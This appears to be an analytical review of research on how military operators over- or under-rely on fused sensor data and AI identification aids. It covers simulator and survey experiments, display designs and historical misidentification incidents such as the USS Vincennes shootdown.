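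In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (2001), Mary Dzindolet and her colleagues asked students to decide whether pictures of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier, with help from aids of varying reliability. Overreliance was more common than underreliance. In *The perceived utility of human and automated aids in a visual detection task* (2002), however, they found that people tended to rely on themselves. Participants rated automated aids above human ones on questionnaires but disregarded the automated aids more often in practice. The researchers attributed this to people expecting machines to be perfect, which makes a machine's errors stand out.

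Differences between the tasks may explain part of this reversal. In the later work, some participants had to choose in advance whether their own answers or the aid's would count towards a reward. They had to judge who was better overall, and an aid's remembered mistakes may weigh heavily in that judgement. Someone who is unsure about one picture and can see the aid's answer on the screen only has to decide about that picture.

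In *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation* (2007), Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon pooled the results of earlier experiments and estimated that when an aid was less than about 70 per cent reliable, people did worse with it than without it. The figure became a popular rule of thumb for designers.

The 70 per cent threshold is disputable as a general minimum because it comes from a trend across different tasks, and the accuracy at which an aid starts to help must depend on how well people do alone. An aid that is right 65 per cent of the time could help an operator who is right 55 per cent of the time, but would probably distract one who is right 95 per cent of the time. The threshold also doesn't specify which answers the percentage covers. In the base-rate example, the aid passes if designers count all its answers (90 per cent correct) and fails if they count only its alarms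 (32 per cent), yet those alarms would still be useful to a crew that could check them quickly. The 70 per cent figure is a reasonable warning about poor aids, but designers should not use it to approve or reject one.

### An F-16 experiment with misleading fused scores

*Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) describes the experiment closest to the patrol's problem, in which researchers deliberately made a fused confidence score wrong. In an F-16 simulator, 28 people directed four uncrewed aircraft from a tablet in the cockpit. Half were military pilots with an average of about 1,600 flight hours, and the rest had little or no flying experience.

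Participants flew four missions of up to 15 minutes against enemy air defences. Each mission had five tracks, each a real target or a decoy. For each track, the tablet displayed a fused score from 0 to 100 per cent, based on the uncrewed aircraft's sensors. Under the rules of engagement, participants were to treat a score above 80 per cent as a recommendation to attack. They could also open the data from each aircraft to check the fused score. After they attacked a track or dismissed it as a decoy, they saw a message saying whether they had been right.

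The experimenters controlled whether each fused score pointed to the correct answer. They also varied the workload by making some fishing boats hostile in two of the missions, so participants had to fly around them. Participants could rate their trust from 1 to 5 on the tablet at any time, and the rating box began to blink after 45 seconds without a rating.

Participants trusted the system more when it was more accurate, giving it an average rating of 3.82 in the two "good" missions and 2.37 in the two "bad" ones. They also followed more of its recommendations in the good missions and identified more tracks correctly. They were right to follow fewer recommendations when the scores were misleading, but they did not fully make up for the bad scores, even though they could open the underlying sensor data. Scielzo and Lin do not report how often participants opened the data, so it is hard to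 know whether they failed to check it or checked it and still got the wrong answer. The rules of engagement may also have encouraged them to act on high scores they doubted.

Scielzo and Lin conclude that accuracy early in a mission anchored trust, which changed little when accuracy later changed. This conclusion depends on the order of good and bad scores, but the paper gives two different orders for missions 3 and 4.

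| Mission | Hostile boats | Scores according to the table | Scores according to the text | Group in the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Three wrong, then two right | Three wrong, then two right | Bad |
| 2 | Yes | All right | All right | Good |
| 3 | No | All wrong | Three right, then two wrong | Good |
| 4 | No | Two right, then three wrong | All wrong | Bad |

The text is more likely to be correct. Trust was significantly higher in mission 3 than in missions 1 and 4, and did not differ significantly from trust in mission 2. This pattern would be very strange if every score in mission 3 had been wrong.

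Even on that reading, the evidence for anchoring is limited. Mission 3 had three right scores and mission 1 had two, so higher trust in mission 3 might partly reflect better accuracy. Mission 1 also had hostile boats, unlike mission 3. Every participant flew the same combinations, so the analysis cannot separate the order of the errors from these differences. The strongest evidence for anchoring is that trust in mission 3 stayed close to trust in mission 2 even though two of mission 3's five scores were wrong, but a small study can easily miss a moderate difference.

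The relationship between trust and performance is also less clear than the paper's discussion suggests. Of the study's two trust measures, only a questionnaire filled in after each mission significantly predicted correct identifications and compliance with recommendations, with correlations of 0.41 and 0.48. The continuous rating did not significantly predict either, although the discussion describes both measures as related to performance. Participants filled in the questionnaire after seeing how each of their decisions turned out, and good scores would have raised their trust. The correlations could therefore appear even if trust had no effect on what participants did.

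Scielzo and Lin work for CAE USA, a simulation and training company that funded the study and helped develop the continuous rating. They recommend the rating for future systems. The results support using it to record how people feel about a system, but not to predict when a pilot would accept a wrong score. The researchers had hoped wrist sensors would also help measure trust, but the simulator's metal shell interfered with the wireless signal and they lost much of the data.

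### Army aviators and the gap between trust and use

*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), a study at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, found an even weaker link between what people said and what they did. It tested 17 Army aviators on a computer task with four simultaneous jobs: monitoring systems, answering radio calls, tracking a target and managing resources. Software could take over any of the four. The aviators could switch it on themselves or accept a prompt that appeared when their performance fell below a threshold.

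Each aviator completed four trials of about five minutes. The automation was 70 per cent reliable in two trials and 90 per cent reliable in the other two. The researchers measured the aviators' general willingness to trust technology before the trials and their trust in this system after each one. The software logged when the automation was on.

Aviators who were more trusting in general also reported more trust in this system. But neither kind of trust significantly predicted whether they switched the automation on, accepted a prompt, or left it running. The automation's reliability did not predict its use either. Seventeen aviators are too few to rule out a modest relationship, though a strong one would probably have shown up.

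The task mattered much more. Participants switched on the automation for resource management in 59 of 68 trials and for tracking in 51, but for radio calls in only 25 and for system monitoring in only 24. Resource management and tracking need continuous attention, so automating them relieves the operator more. The aviators may have judged the automation by how much work it saved them, and considered even 70 per cent reliability good enough for that.

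Task scores were about one point higher for every extra 10 percentage points of time that the automation was on. If the automation caused this improvement, the aviators who left it off relied on it too little. But the aviators chose when to use it, so other explanations are possible. Using the automation did not reduce their reported workload, perhaps because they kept watching it.

Accuracy had a large effect on behaviour in the F-16 results and none in the Army results, probably mainly because the F-16 experiment changed accuracy much more. It included one mission in which every fused score was right and another in which every score was wrong, with a message after each decision. The Army automation went from 70 to 90 per cent accuracy, and its errors were slower responses and looser control, which are harder to notice while doing four jobs. The smaller change is more realistic for a fusion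 agent in service. For example, an image classifier's accuracy might fall from 90 to 70 per cent when the crew flies over unfamiliar waters, and no message would alert them to each error.

### West Point cadets and wrong advice

Neither of these experiments reports acceptance of right and wrong advice separately. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) designed a survey experiment to measure the two separately. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. To make the groups similar, they limited the public sample to people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

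Respondents had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They then usually received advice, which they could follow or ignore. The survey attributed the advice to either an AI or a human analyst, and described the source as either extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. Each respondent judged ten aircraft, five of which showed enough features for them to check the advice.

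In those five easier rounds, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of the trials with AI advice, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. These figures understate how often people follow wrong advice when they receive it, because they include trials in which the advice was right. The researchers estimate that, when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences between respondents.

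The study's figures for underreliance may be too high. Kahn and colleagues report "algorithm aversion" in 44.4 per cent of cadets' trials and 45.1 per cent of the public's, and conclude that people were much more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice. But they count everyone who received correct advice and did not change their answer, which seems to include people who were already right and agreed with the AI.

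The numbers support this reading. The paper describes an analysis of advice that contradicted the first answer, but the analysis contains 516 trials, nearly as many as would be expected for AI advice of any kind. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, the expected total is about 524. The advice was right in about half of the 516, so a rate of 44.4 per cent would mean that cadets rejected nearly nine in ten pieces of right advice. That is hard to believe of people who answered 77 per cent of the practice questions correctly. Most of them probably already had the right answer.

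The counts suggest that cadets were better than the public at telling right advice from wrong, and not just more stubborn, though they changed their answers only about half as often overall. If exactly half the advice was right, cadets changed their answer after about 11 per cent of right advice and the public after about 10 per cent. Cadets probably had fewer mistakes to correct, so they made at least as much use of right advice as the public did, and they followed wrong advice less than half as often.

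The public's low skill at the task is one likely reason. They answered only 52 per cent of the practice questions correctly, barely better than guessing, and somebody who cannot tell the aircraft apart has little reason to prefer their own answer. The difference remained when the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice questions are a crude measure of skill. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets took it in 2025, when AI was much more familiar. The researchers plausibly suggest that military education helped, but the comparison cannot separate its effect from these other differences.

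Cadets and the public reported almost the same trust in AI (0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1). As with the Army aviators, a questionnaire would not have revealed the difference in behaviour.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the source as extensively tested (8.5 per cent, against 4.6). Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of good calibration. The cadets responded sensibly to what they were told, but the description was unrelated to the source's accuracy in the experiment. Both kinds of source were right about half the time, which is no better than chance with two possible answers, so the cadets' caution suited this aid. With an aid that was right 90 per cent of the time, the same caution might have reduced their accuracy.

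### Pilots who prefer a human adviser

Cadets changed their answers about equally often for an AI and for a human analyst, but aircrew in a French experiment preferred the human when they had to choose between the two. In *Confiance et biais d'automatisation*, Marchand, Maille and colleagues (2024) tested 37 student military pilots and 37 operational pilots and navigators. The task imitated a close air support mission, in which an aircraft attacks ground targets near friendly troops. The operational group had flown such missions, while the students knew about them only in theory.

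In each trial, a human controller on the ground and an AI-equipped drone provided different pictures of the supposed target. The screen showed a reliability of 20, 50, 70 or 90 per cent for each source. Each participant made 64 choices, with five seconds for each. The researchers had selected the pairs of pictures so that neither looked more convincing, so the stated reliability was the only useful evidence.

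| | Student pilots | Operational aircrew |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the human when the human was more reliable | 76% | 89% |
| Chose the AI when the AI was more reliable | 63% | 72% |
| Chose the human when they were equally reliable | 60% | 71% |

Students and operational aircrew usually picked the source with the higher stated reliability, but they did so less often when that source was the AI. Students passed over a more reliable AI in 37 per cent of trials, and aircrew did so in 28 per cent. This underreliance can lower accuracy. Suppose the AI is 90 per cent reliable and the human 70 per cent, their errors are independent, and exactly one of them is right. A crew that always chose the AI would be right 79 per cent of the time, while a crew that chose it in only 72 per cent of such cases would be right 63 per cent of the time.

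When the human and the AI were equally reliable, neither choice was better, but participants still tended to prefer the human. Marchand and colleagues had expected the older, more experienced operational aircrew to favour the AI, but this group favoured the human. They describe the preference as stronger among the aircrew (71 per cent) than among the students (60 per cent), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The students' preference for the human also fell just short of significance.

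Some preference for the human is understandable, because operational aircrew have worked with human controllers but never with the imaginary drone. They may also give less weight to a stated reliability of 90 per cent when it describes a machine they have never used. The researchers conclude that automation bias did not appear in their experiment. This is true if automation bias means preferring machines to people, but the task gave participants nothing to check, so it could not show whether they would accept a machine's answer without looking at the evidence.

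The French results may differ from those at West Point because the French pilots had to reject one adviser to follow the other, which probably drew more attention to who was giving the advice. The West Point cadets saw one adviser at a time and compared the advice with what the aircraft looked like. On the patrol aircraft, the nearest equivalent to the pilots' choice is a disagreement between the fusion software and a colleague looking at the camera picture. The French results suggest that an experienced crew would lean towards the colleague, which might be right if the colleague had evidence that the software lacked.

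### Workload and expertise

Aviators in the Army study were more likely to accept a prompt when they reported a higher workload. Their average workload rating was 20.8 when they accepted and 15.9 when they did not. This supports what designers often assume, that busy operators will accept more of what a machine tells them. However, the prompts appeared when an aviator was doing badly at one of the jobs, and accepting a prompt left the aviator with less to do.

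An earlier experiment by the group behind the F-16 study found no such effect. Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, had 28 people direct drones to find and supply tornado survivors while software suggested flight paths. Participants supervised four drones in some missions and eight drones over a larger area in others. They found 91 per cent of survivors with four drones and 83 per cent with eight, but their trust and responses to suggestions did not change significantly.

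In the F-16 experiment, people who reported a higher workload in mission 1 followed fewer recommendations and identified fewer tracks correctly. That is the opposite of the Army result, but the correlation appeared in only one of the four missions. It also compares different people within a mission, and those who found the mission hard may have been struggling with the whole task.

These results make more sense if workload affects reliance mainly by leaving operators less time to check the agent's suggestions. In the drone experiment, participants could check a suggested path by clicking on it and looking at a map, and they did so for 81 per cent of the sets of suggestions they received. They accepted a set without reading it only 23 times out of 841. Hartzler and colleagues suspect that even eight drones left participants enough time to check. A patrol crew with eleven contacts and one camera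 has much less spare capacity. A check takes 20 seconds of camera time and accepting a label takes one click, so a heavy workload would probably make this crew more likely to accept the agent's suggestions, as it did the aviators.

The effect of expertise also varied across studies. The cadets had an advantage in a task where they could use their skill to check the advice against the aircraft's shape. The French aircrew had no way to check the advice, so their experience could affect only how they used the reliability figures and whom they preferred. In the F-16 study, the pilots said they were more willing to trust technology in general than the non-pilots did, but they were also about 17 years older on average, so age could account for the difference. In the Army study, flight hours did not predict performance.

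An experienced image analyst is more likely to catch a wrong label when they can examine a clear picture of the ship, but may have no advantage over a novice if the screen shows only "warship, 94 per cent".

### Early errors, false alarms and misses

The tornado experiment tests the effect of early errors better than the F-16 one because every mission had two periods of good suggestions and two of poor ones, and only their order differed. The researchers used both orders at each level of workload. When a mission began with poor suggestions, participants accepted fewer of the good ones and rejected more of them. The early mistakes apparently led them to underrely on the software after it improved.

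The participants' trust ratings showed a slightly different pattern. Trust was lower after a poor start than after a good one during the first period (2.66, compared with 2.98), but average ratings for whole missions did not differ significantly. In the F-16 study, they differed greatly. Differences between the tasks may again explain this. The drone software alternated between good and poor every three minutes, so participants soon saw evidence against each impression they formed, and only 15 of the 28 reported noticing any change in quality. In the F-16 mission, a wrong fused score could lead a participant to attack a decoy, and a message then reported the mistake.

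The agent's early labels on the patrol could lead the crew to rely on it too little or too much. If it mislabels the first two ships of the day, the crew may waste camera time checking correct labels for the next hour. If it labels the first ten correctly in familiar waters, the crew may keep accepting its labels after flying to an area that the classifier's training data didn't cover.

Operators' reliance also depends on the type of error the aid makes. Too many false alarms teach operators to ignore alarms, often called the "cry wolf" effect. Misses are expected to teach them to keep checking the raw data even when the aid reports nothing. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley found that these effects were not fully separate. False alarms made people slower to respond to alarms and also less willing to rely on the aid when it was silent,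 and they harmed performance more than misses did.

The more recent studies don't settle whether this holds for identifying ships or aircraft. The F-16 system could mistake a decoy for a target or a target for a decoy, but Scielzo and Lin report a single accuracy figure. Kahn and colleagues likewise group together two kinds of wrong advice, that an aircraft was friendly and that it was hostile. They also note that their design could not measure errors of omission, where an operator fails to act because the machine gave no warning.

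Such errors are hard to study and dangerous in service because operators seldom find out about them. In the base-rate example, the crew would discover most of the 95 false alarms by looking at the ships, but might never learn of the five hostile ships that the aid missed. The crew would therefore complain about the false alarms, and engineers could respond by raising the threshold. At the stricter setting described above, the crew would see only seven false alarms among about 35 alarms and would probably trust the aid much more, even though it would now miss 22 hostile ships instead of five.

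## What helps operators judge when the fused picture is wrong?

Telling operators to be more sceptical changes only how readily they reject the fused picture (their bias), so a useful remedy has to improve their ability to tell when it is wrong (their sensitivity). Designers have tried explanations, confidence displays, access to the underlying sensor data, training, and software that monitors the operator's decisions. Several of these change what operators do without making them better at spotting mistakes.

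### Explaining what the agent is doing

Much of the research on explanations uses a model that Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) set out for the US Army in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*. It has three levels, which correspond to noticing what is happening, understanding it and predicting what comes next. On the patrol aircraft, they might look like this:

| Level | Question it answers | What the patrol's screen might show |
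|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is the agent doing? | Pointing the camera at the northern contact to find out whether it is a warship |
| 2 | Why? | The emitter match suggests a warship, and a camera look should tell us more than a radar look |
| 3 | What does it expect? | A 57 per cent chance of a "warship" result, and no view of the other ten contacts for 20 seconds |

In experiments published by NATO, an agent offered operators two plans, and the second was better in three of eight cases, so operators had good reason to check the first. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) review earlier experiments in which people managed uncrewed vehicles with an agent's advice. They report that more transparency led people to use the advice more accurately, without slowing their decisions or increasing their workload.

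Their own experiment shows where such an improvement can come from. They asked 131 students to choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. An aid recommended one of the two and was right 75 per cent of the time. In half the missions, it showed only how much weight it gave each criterion. In the other half, it also showed which vehicle it rated better on each criterion and how it calculated the scores. If the aid left out rain on a vehicle's route, for example, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not on the aid's graph, so participants could find the mistake by comparing the two.

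With the fuller display, participants accepted more of the right advice, made correct decisions faster, and reported less workload and more trust. However, they did not reject significantly more of the wrong advice, even though the evidence of each mistake was on the screen. Their sensitivity rose because they recognised right advice more often, and their bias shifted further towards agreeing with the aid. The fuller display therefore has a real benefit, but it is not much help to a crew worried about a wrong identity. Tatasciore and colleagues also cite a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which more transparency made people worse at rejecting wrong advice, perhaps because a detailed explanation makes a wrong answer more convincing.

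### Does more explanation make operators complacent?

Explanations helped people catch mistakes in an experiment reported in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017). Sixty participants guided a three-vehicle convoy through a simulated town while watching for hostile people and reading messages from their command. An agent called RoboLeader suggested 18 route changes, six of which were wrong. Participants could recognise the wrong ones from the messages.

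One group of 20 saw only the suggestions, and a second group also saw the reason for each. A third group saw the reason and the age of the information behind it, such as one, four or six hours.

| | Suggestion only | With reason | With reason and age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Average decision time for wrong suggestions | 3.8 s | 3.0 s | 3.4 s |

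Participants accepted about two-thirds fewer wrong suggestions when they were given reasons, but adding the age of the information removed most of this benefit. Reading the reasons did not significantly change decision times. These times are doubtful, however, because the report's overall averages are lower than its averages for both right and wrong decisions (six to eight seconds), which is impossible. The simulation also paused once a participant had acknowledged a suggestion, so participants were under less time pressure than a real crew.

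RoboLeader's reasons may have worked better than the 2024 experiment's detailed display because they were easier to check. With RoboLeader, a participant could compare one reason with one message from command, while the students in the 2024 experiment had to compare several numbers on a graph with symbols on a map. Neither experiment tested this explanation, but it suggests that designers should give operators a short claim they can compare with something they already know.

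Wright and colleagues think the age of the information made the reasons ambiguous. Someone who learns that a report is four hours old still does not know whether it is true. The patrol crew need to know how old an entry in the emitter library is, but a date alone may not be enough. The display could also show how much the age might matter, for example "73 per cent if merchant ships now carry this radar".

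In a second experiment, participants also saw information about the route RoboLeader recommended. Giving reasons for the suggestions then had little effect on how many wrong ones participants accepted, and individual differences mattered more. Showing the age of the information again seemed to encourage complacency, as participants decided faster and performed worse. More explanation can therefore reduce or increase complacency, depending on what it adds to what the operator can already see.

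### Confidence displays

A confidence display is meant to help operators decide when to check. In the 2024 experiment, 67 of the 131 students also saw each of the aid's recommendations labelled "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The labels were accurate, and the students had learned that they meant 90 and 60 per cent confidence.

Overall, these students did no better than those without confidence information, and their average decision time, workload and trust did not differ significantly either. But when advice was labelled only somewhat confident, they rejected more of it, both wrong and right, took longer to reach correct decisions and reported more workload. Their ability to tell right advice from wrong did not change significantly. The labels made them more willing to accept advice in some cases and less willing in others, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

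A calculation shows why the benefit was likely to be small. It assumes that all mistakes are equally serious and that the operator has a sensitivity of 1.4, like the trusting and sceptical operators in the earlier example. An operator who knows only that the aid is right 75 per cent of the time, and sets the best bias for that figure, will be right in about 81.5 per cent of cases. One who also knows the confidence level, and sets the best bias for each level, will be right in about 83.8 per cent. Perfect use of the labels would therefore add only about two percentage points, because an operator who sees a confidence of 60 per cent does not learn from it which four in ten recommendations are wrong.

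Confidence displays can help more when the aid's accuracy differs more between confidence levels. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an earlier study by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots with a confidence display were less likely to accept wrong advice about ice on the aircraft. The aid was right 89 per cent of the time when its confidence was high and only 25 per cent of the time when it was low. Pilots could do well by always rejecting low-confidence advice, and some reported doing so. However, few designers would deliberately field an aid that is often worse than chance.

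Tatasciore and colleagues also point out that graded alarms helped in experiments where people had a second task. Busy operators may gain more from a label that helps them decide where to spend their limited time. In two experiments by Bartlett and McCarley, however, people judging whether a pattern contained more blue or orange dots did no better when the aid showed its certainty as a number, whether as a percentage or a ratio such as 39 to 1.

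The main drawback of a confidence display is the extra time operators spend on low-confidence cases. That time is well spent only if the machine's score is well calibrated. In the patrol's double-counting example, a display of "94 per cent" would encourage the operator to check some other contact instead. The F-16 study showed a similar danger, since participants could not fully make up for misleading fused scores.

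### Showing uncertainty to soldiers

A display of uncertainty can also make people less cautious. *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) tested 36 US soldiers in virtual reality and analysed results from 29. Each soldier had to decide whether a camouflaged figure walking towards them was friendly or an enemy, while watching nearby windows for a civilian. The researchers blended friendly and enemy camouflage to make some figures harder to identify, and started each figure either 50 or 75 metres away.

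In one condition, the soldiers saw only a box around the figure. In the other two, they also saw a simulated threat estimate, shown as either a partly filled bar or a row of ten dots. The estimate changed ten times a second. As the figure approached, the changes became smaller and the estimate more accurate. The changing display imitates a hypothetical outcome plot, which shows uncertainty as a series of possible values instead of one value with an error bar.

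Soldiers made mistakes in 48 per cent of cases when the camouflage was almost evenly mixed and 27 per cent when it was unmixed. There was little evidence that either threat display changed the overall error rate. But the displays did seem to change the kind of mistake that soldiers made when the camouflage was unmixed:

| Share of answers that were wrong | Box only | Bar | Dots |
|---|---|---|---|
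| Near figure, answer "enemy" | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Near figure, answer "friendly" | 34% | 27% | 28% |
| Far figure, answer "enemy" | 18% | 39% | 33% |
| Far figure, answer "friendly" | 38% | 39% | 37% |

Soldiers shown only a box were cautious about answering "enemy" and were usually right when they did. With a threat display, they lost this caution for distant figures, and about a third or more of their "enemy" answers were wrong, which in combat could lead them to shoot at their own side.

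Gardony and colleagues conclude that soldiers trusted the display more when they could not see the figure well. This is plausible, and a patrol crew would be most likely to rely on a fused score in the same conditions. The evidence is uncertain, however, because the sample is small and the paper gives a range of 1 to 22 per cent for the bar's 39 per cent, which must be a misprint. A programming error also delayed the far figures by about a second, so the researchers could not measure whether reading the displays took extra time.

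### Which display would show that 94 per cent should be 75?

The patrol's fusion software displayed 94 per cent instead of 75 because it counted the emitter evidence twice, once directly and once through the image classifier. Most ways of giving the operator access to each sensor's evidence would not reveal this mistake.

| Display | What the operator sees | Would it reveal the mistake? |
|---|---|---|
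| Fused score | Warship, 94 per cent | No |
| Likelihood ratio for each sensor | Radar 3, emitter 6, image 8 | No, because three sensors seem to agree |
| Camera picture | The ship itself | Not directly, though a clear picture may settle the ship's identity |
| Inputs to each result | Image classifier: picture and emitter label | Yes, if the operator understands double counting |
| Classifier's answer from the picture alone | "Warship" or "cargo vessel" | Yes, if the answer changes |

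The list of likelihood ratios may do harm because it makes the 94 per cent look well supported. The list of inputs contains the clue an operator needs, but few people would notice it and know what it meant while watching eleven contacts.

The last display is more practical. Suppose the aircraft still has the older classifier, which uses only the picture. If that classifier also returns "warship", its ratio of 8 is independent evidence and 94 per cent is right after all. If it returns "cargo vessel", the probability of a warship is only 31 per cent. The average of these two probabilities, weighted by how often each answer occurs, has to be 75 per cent, so the older classifier would return "warship" in about seven in ten such cases and "cargo vessel" in the rest. This assumes that the new classifier's answer adds no information to the older classifier's answer and the emitter label. Software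 could run both classifiers on every picture and alert the operator only when they disagreed, so the other cases would take none of the operator's time.

Engineers who knew about the double counting would do better to correct the fusion software. Access to single-sensor evidence is most useful for catching mistakes that nobody has foreseen or that software cannot easily detect. For instance, a display could draw the bearing of a military radar signal across the map. If the line passed close to two ships, the operator could see that the software might have assigned the signal to the wrong one.

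The main drawback of checking the evidence is the time it takes. If an operator needs ten seconds to open and read the evidence for one contact, eleven contacts will take nearly two minutes. Participants in the tornado experiment checked most suggestions, but they probably had time to spare. The experiments on transparency kept the explanations on the screen, so they do not show whether a busy operator would open a separate display. It may be best to keep the most informative picture or bearing line visible beside the fused score and put the rest one click away.

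### Explaining a learned radar controller

An operator may also need to know why an agent keeps pointing a sensor at one ship, which is hard to find out when the agent is a neural network. In *Explainable AI for Radar Resource Management*, Lu, Gursoy and colleagues (2025) apply a method called local interpretable model-agnostic explanations (LIME) to their learned controller, which divides a radar's time among up to five targets.

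LIME finds a simple formula that imitates the agent's behaviour in situations close to the present one. In this version, the agent's input has 16 numbers: two position coordinates and a tracking error for each target, and the current penalty for exceeding the time budget. The software creates 10,000 slightly altered copies of this input and records how the agent would divide the radar's time for each. It then finds the coefficients v and constant b that minimise

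Σ wₖ × [π(sₖ) − (v·sₖ + b)]² + c‖v‖²

where sₖ is an altered input, π(sₖ) is the agent's decision for it, and wₖ gives more weight to inputs that resemble the original. The last term discourages large coefficients. Each remaining coefficient shows how strongly one input affects the decision. For example, a large positive coefficient for a ship's tracking error means that the agent spends longer on the ship when its position is uncertain.

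Ordinary LIME changes every number separately, which produces unrealistic situations, such as a distant target with an unusually small tracking error. Lu and colleagues' version, DL-LIME, therefore changes only the positions and the penalty, and uses a second neural network to predict the corresponding tracking errors.

DL-LIME imitated the agent more closely than ordinary LIME, with an average error of 1.95 compared with 2.27. The paper's results table gives no unit, but the error formula compares tracking times. If the errors are in seconds, 1.95 is very large for a radar that has only 2.5 seconds to divide among all its tasks. The explanation's decisions also scored slightly better than the agent's when the researchers used them to control the radar. This is odd because an explanation is supposed to reproduce what the agent does, including its mistakes.

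Each explanation took 1.70 seconds to compute, compared with 0.42 for ordinary LIME. The agent makes a new decision every 2.5 seconds, so an operator would have less than a second to read the explanation before it was out of date. The explanations would be more suitable for reviewing a puzzling decision after a mission. All the performance measures are computational, and none involves an operator. The explanations would also not reveal a wrong identity, because identity is not among the agent's inputs.

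### Training operators for failures

Training takes time before the mission instead of during it. In *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021) compared two kinds of training with a control version. Each of their 30 teams had a navigator, a photographer and a pilot who together used a simulated drone to photograph targets. Participants believed the pilot was a computer program, but it was a researcher following a script.

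All three kinds of training took about 70 minutes. In trust-calibration training, participants learned that the pilot was still in development and would make mistakes, and that they should keep trying when it did. During practice, the pilot responded slowly and participants had to resend a message. In coordination training, the pilot shared or requested important information after 20 seconds instead of the usual 60, to encourage participants to pass on information without being asked.

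The teams then flew five 40-minute missions, with two failures in each mission after the first. In some failures, equipment such as a display or a communication link stopped working. In others, the pilot itself failed. It might misunderstand messages, or fly towards an enemy location while reporting that it was on course, as if somebody had hijacked it.

Teams with trust-calibration training reported more trust in the pilot at the end than the other teams on a single question, but a longer questionnaire showed no significant difference. The trained teams also performed no better than the control teams. The researchers describe the training as making trust more robust, but trust that persists through repeated failures is not necessarily well calibrated. To show calibration, they would have had to compare trust with the pilot's actual reliability.

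Coordination training worked better. Teams that received it overcame more of the pilot's failures than the control teams and processed targets faster. Johnson and colleagues had expected the training to help with equipment failures, but it made no significant difference there, so the result needs confirmation. Still, a habit of sharing information would plausibly help a team notice that its pilot was going the wrong way.

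A patrol crew could practise the same habit. The operator watching the electronic support receiver could read out the bearing of each new military signal, and the camera operator could then check whether another ship lay in that direction. This would take a few seconds per signal and some of both operators' attention. A general warning that the fusion software makes mistakes would take less time, but it would not tell the crew where to look.

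### Software that checks the operator

Cognitive Shadow is a project involving researchers at two Canadian universities and the defence company Thales. Its software learns from experts' past decisions, and can either recommend an answer before the operator decides or give feedback when the operator departs from the learned pattern. A newer version is also designed to predict when its advice will be unreliable, by learning the kinds of situations in which it has been wrong before.

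The maritime project has so far published a baseline of people working without the software. In *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment* (Schulze, Gallant and colleagues, 2026), 35 participants, mostly students, classified 30 ships in each of several 12-minute scenarios. Each ship had seven features, such as whether its identification transponder was on, and participants had to count how many were suspicious. Up to two meant "friendly", three or four "uncertain", and five or more "suspect". Some features changed during the scenario, so participants had to keep checking.

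Participants classified about 81 per cent of ships correctly, after the researchers excluded four people with unusually low scores. Most mistakes rated ships as less threatening than they were. In the three main scenarios, participants did not label between 25 and 40 per cent of the suspect ships as suspect, but more than 90 per cent of the ships they did label suspect were. Schulze and colleagues see this as a cautious strategy to avoid overstating threats, but participants may instead have sometimes failed to notice that a ship's features had changed.

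These results leave plenty of room for the software to help, and the researchers plan to test its effects on performance, workload and trust. But the task follows a simple counting rule that an ordinary program could apply perfectly, so an improvement would not show that Cognitive Shadow had captured expert judgement. The researchers also plan to train the software on the baseline data. If they don't correct the participants' answers first, it may learn to understate threats as the participants did.

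The extra time will depend on how often the software interrupts. If it queried one in five of an operator's decisions and each query took ten seconds to resolve, 30 ships would add a minute of work to a 12-minute scenario. The software would also check the operator's decisions against the same features the operator had seen. If the fusion system had assigned a military radar signal to the wrong ship, an expert working from that display would probably make the same mistake, and so would a program trained to imitate one.

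## What do wartime failures show about reliance on fused data?

In 1988, 2003 and 2026, US forces killed civilians or friendly aircrew after misidentifying a target. Each time they were using a system that combined data from many sources, but the error occurred at a different point. The crew of the USS Vincennes misread data that their ship had recorded correctly. The Patriot air defence system misclassified friendly aircraft. In Minab, Iran, an outdated record still listed a school as a military site, and the people who prepared the strike apparently did not find out that the site had changed.

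### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that merges radar and other data into tracks. The crew was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter.

The Navy's formal investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's statements with the data Aegis recorded. According to the recordings, the airliner had climbed steadily since take-off and its transponder was sending a civilian code. But crew members told the captain that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, and one reported a military code associated with F-14s.

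The military code may have been a real reply from another aircraft. Flight 655 had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. The operator who queried its transponder had to set the distance from which the equipment accepted replies, and he seems to have left it set near the airfield while the airliner flew away. If so, he attributed one aircraft's reply to another, an association mistake that fusion software can also make.

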